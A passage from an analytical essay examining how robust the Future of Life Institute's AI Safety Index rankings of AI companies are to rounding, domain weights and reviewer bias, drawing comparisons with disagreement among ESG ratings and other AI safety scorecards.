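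Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in six months. During that time the Institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and xAI for the first time didn't answer the survey. xAI may well have become less careful, but its rank alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to its conduct.

### Testing the ranking

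Readers can test how much the ranking depends on any one domain by recalculating it from the published letter grades. The recalculated averages are lower than the official scores because the grades are rounded down.

| Company | Official score | Average of letters | Without current harms | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | D+ |
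| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | F |

If we remove the current harms domain, xAI moves from seventh to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The top four companies keep their places whichever domain we remove.

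Because the scores are rounded, xAI's move is less certain than it looks. Multiplying a company's official score by six gives the sum of its six domain scores, and subtracting the range covered by its letter for current harms leaves a range for the other five. An F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, and a C− everything from 1.7 to just under 2.0. Over the remaining five domains, xAI would average between 0.64 and 0.78, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70. xAI is certain to rank fifth only if its score for current harms was below about 0.3. Otherwise the three companies are too close to separate.

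The test shows only that xAI's position depends on how much weight a reader gives to harm that has already happened, compared with preparation for future harm. It doesn't mean that the Institute should drop the current harms domain. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including minors. A ranking without that evidence would favour xAI but would be no more accurate.

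The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company from a D to a C, the company's overall score would rise by 1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.02. The effect would be larger with fewer reviewers in the domain. Averaging the letter grades puts the two companies in the opposite order.

Basing each company's overall grade on its worst domain would change the grades far more than any adjustment to the weights. Six of the nine companies would fail, and the best grade would be a D+. This rule makes sense if each domain protects against a catastrophe that the others can't prevent. It makes much less sense for a domain such as information sharing, where a poor grade may reflect secrecy more than danger.

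### Why raters disagree

Investors have the same trouble with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six leading ESG agencies. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. So one agency could rate a company as responsible while another rated it as mediocre.

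Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement among three causes.

| Cause | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both count the same things but value them differently | 6% |

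They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that liked a company overall tended to score it well in particular categories too. An analyst's general impression may influence the separate judgements, so a long list of indicators may contain less independent evidence than it seems to.

If AI ratings behave similarly, trackers would resolve more disagreements by publishing how they measured each practice than by debating the weights. There is little evidence on AI, but two existing scorecards can be compared. The Institute's domain on safety frameworks uses indicators developed by SaferAI, whose 2025 assessment put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. The Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind above Meta. Google DeepMind updated its framework between the two assessments, so the rankings may differ because of the update or because the two groups judged differently. Both groups would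 have to score the same version of each framework to find out.

The scorecards differ more obviously in scope. SaferAI graded only frameworks, while the Index also covers incidents, whistleblowing and companies' positions on regulation. The Index leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, but the scorecard of White House commitments included weight security. A company with excellent security that is hostile to regulation could therefore do well on one scorecard and badly on another, even if neither tracker made a mistake.

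The rater effect is a risk for the Index too, because reviewers see the company's name and can grade several domains. Anthropic's lead in most domains could reflect better practice throughout, a favourable general impression, or both. Hiding the names would be difficult, since most reviewers would recognise the company from the evidence. Assigning different reviewers to each domain would be easier and would stop one person's impression from affecting all six grades.

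### One public grade or several indicators

Aldy and Pizer found no single metric good enough, and they point out that the choice of metric can change the result. In one analysis they cite, how countries ranked by effort under the Copenhagen pledges depended on whether the researchers looked at carbon prices or economic costs. Aldy and Pizer regard emphasising one metric over the others, or deciding what level is enough, as a value judgement, and they decline to make it. Anyone who assigns an overall grade makes that judgement for the reader, often without saying so.

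One proposal is to compare countries within groups of similar ones, since it seems odd to rank China against Chad, whose emissions are thousands of times smaller. A tracker of AI developers could likewise group companies by what their models can do.

The argument for a single grade is that it puts pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that visible, comparable grades can counter this by putting companies' reputations at stake. A job applicant or a minister is unlikely to read 37 indicators, but will remember that a company got an F. If a tracker doesn't name a winner, each company can claim to be the winner by quoting its best figure, as A, B and C could.

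It is less clear whether the pressure works. When companies missed their climate targets, their reputations suffered almost no damage, but hardly anyone had reported the failures, and a prominent grade might draw more attention to them. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index, but the ranks don't show whether its earlier grade contributed. A grade can also lead companies to work on the wrong things. If publishing a whistleblowing policy raises a company's average as much as learning to control its most capable model, the company will probably choose the policy because it is easier.

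The two approaches are compatible if the tracker publishes the parts alongside the total. The Institute does this with its domain grades. It could also publish the unrounded scores and the spread of reviewers' grades without revealing who gave which grade. Readers could then apply their own weights and see which positions were secure. The tracker could also list companies in bands instead of exact ranks, with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud sharing a band.

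A single grade is easier to defend when it is tied to a stated decision. A business choosing a supplier needs to know which safeguards are in place now, so it should look at the level and prefer A. A government deciding whether to rely on next year's promises has more reason to look at attainment. B and C did better on that measure, although C's record is weak evidence of whether it would keep a harder promise.
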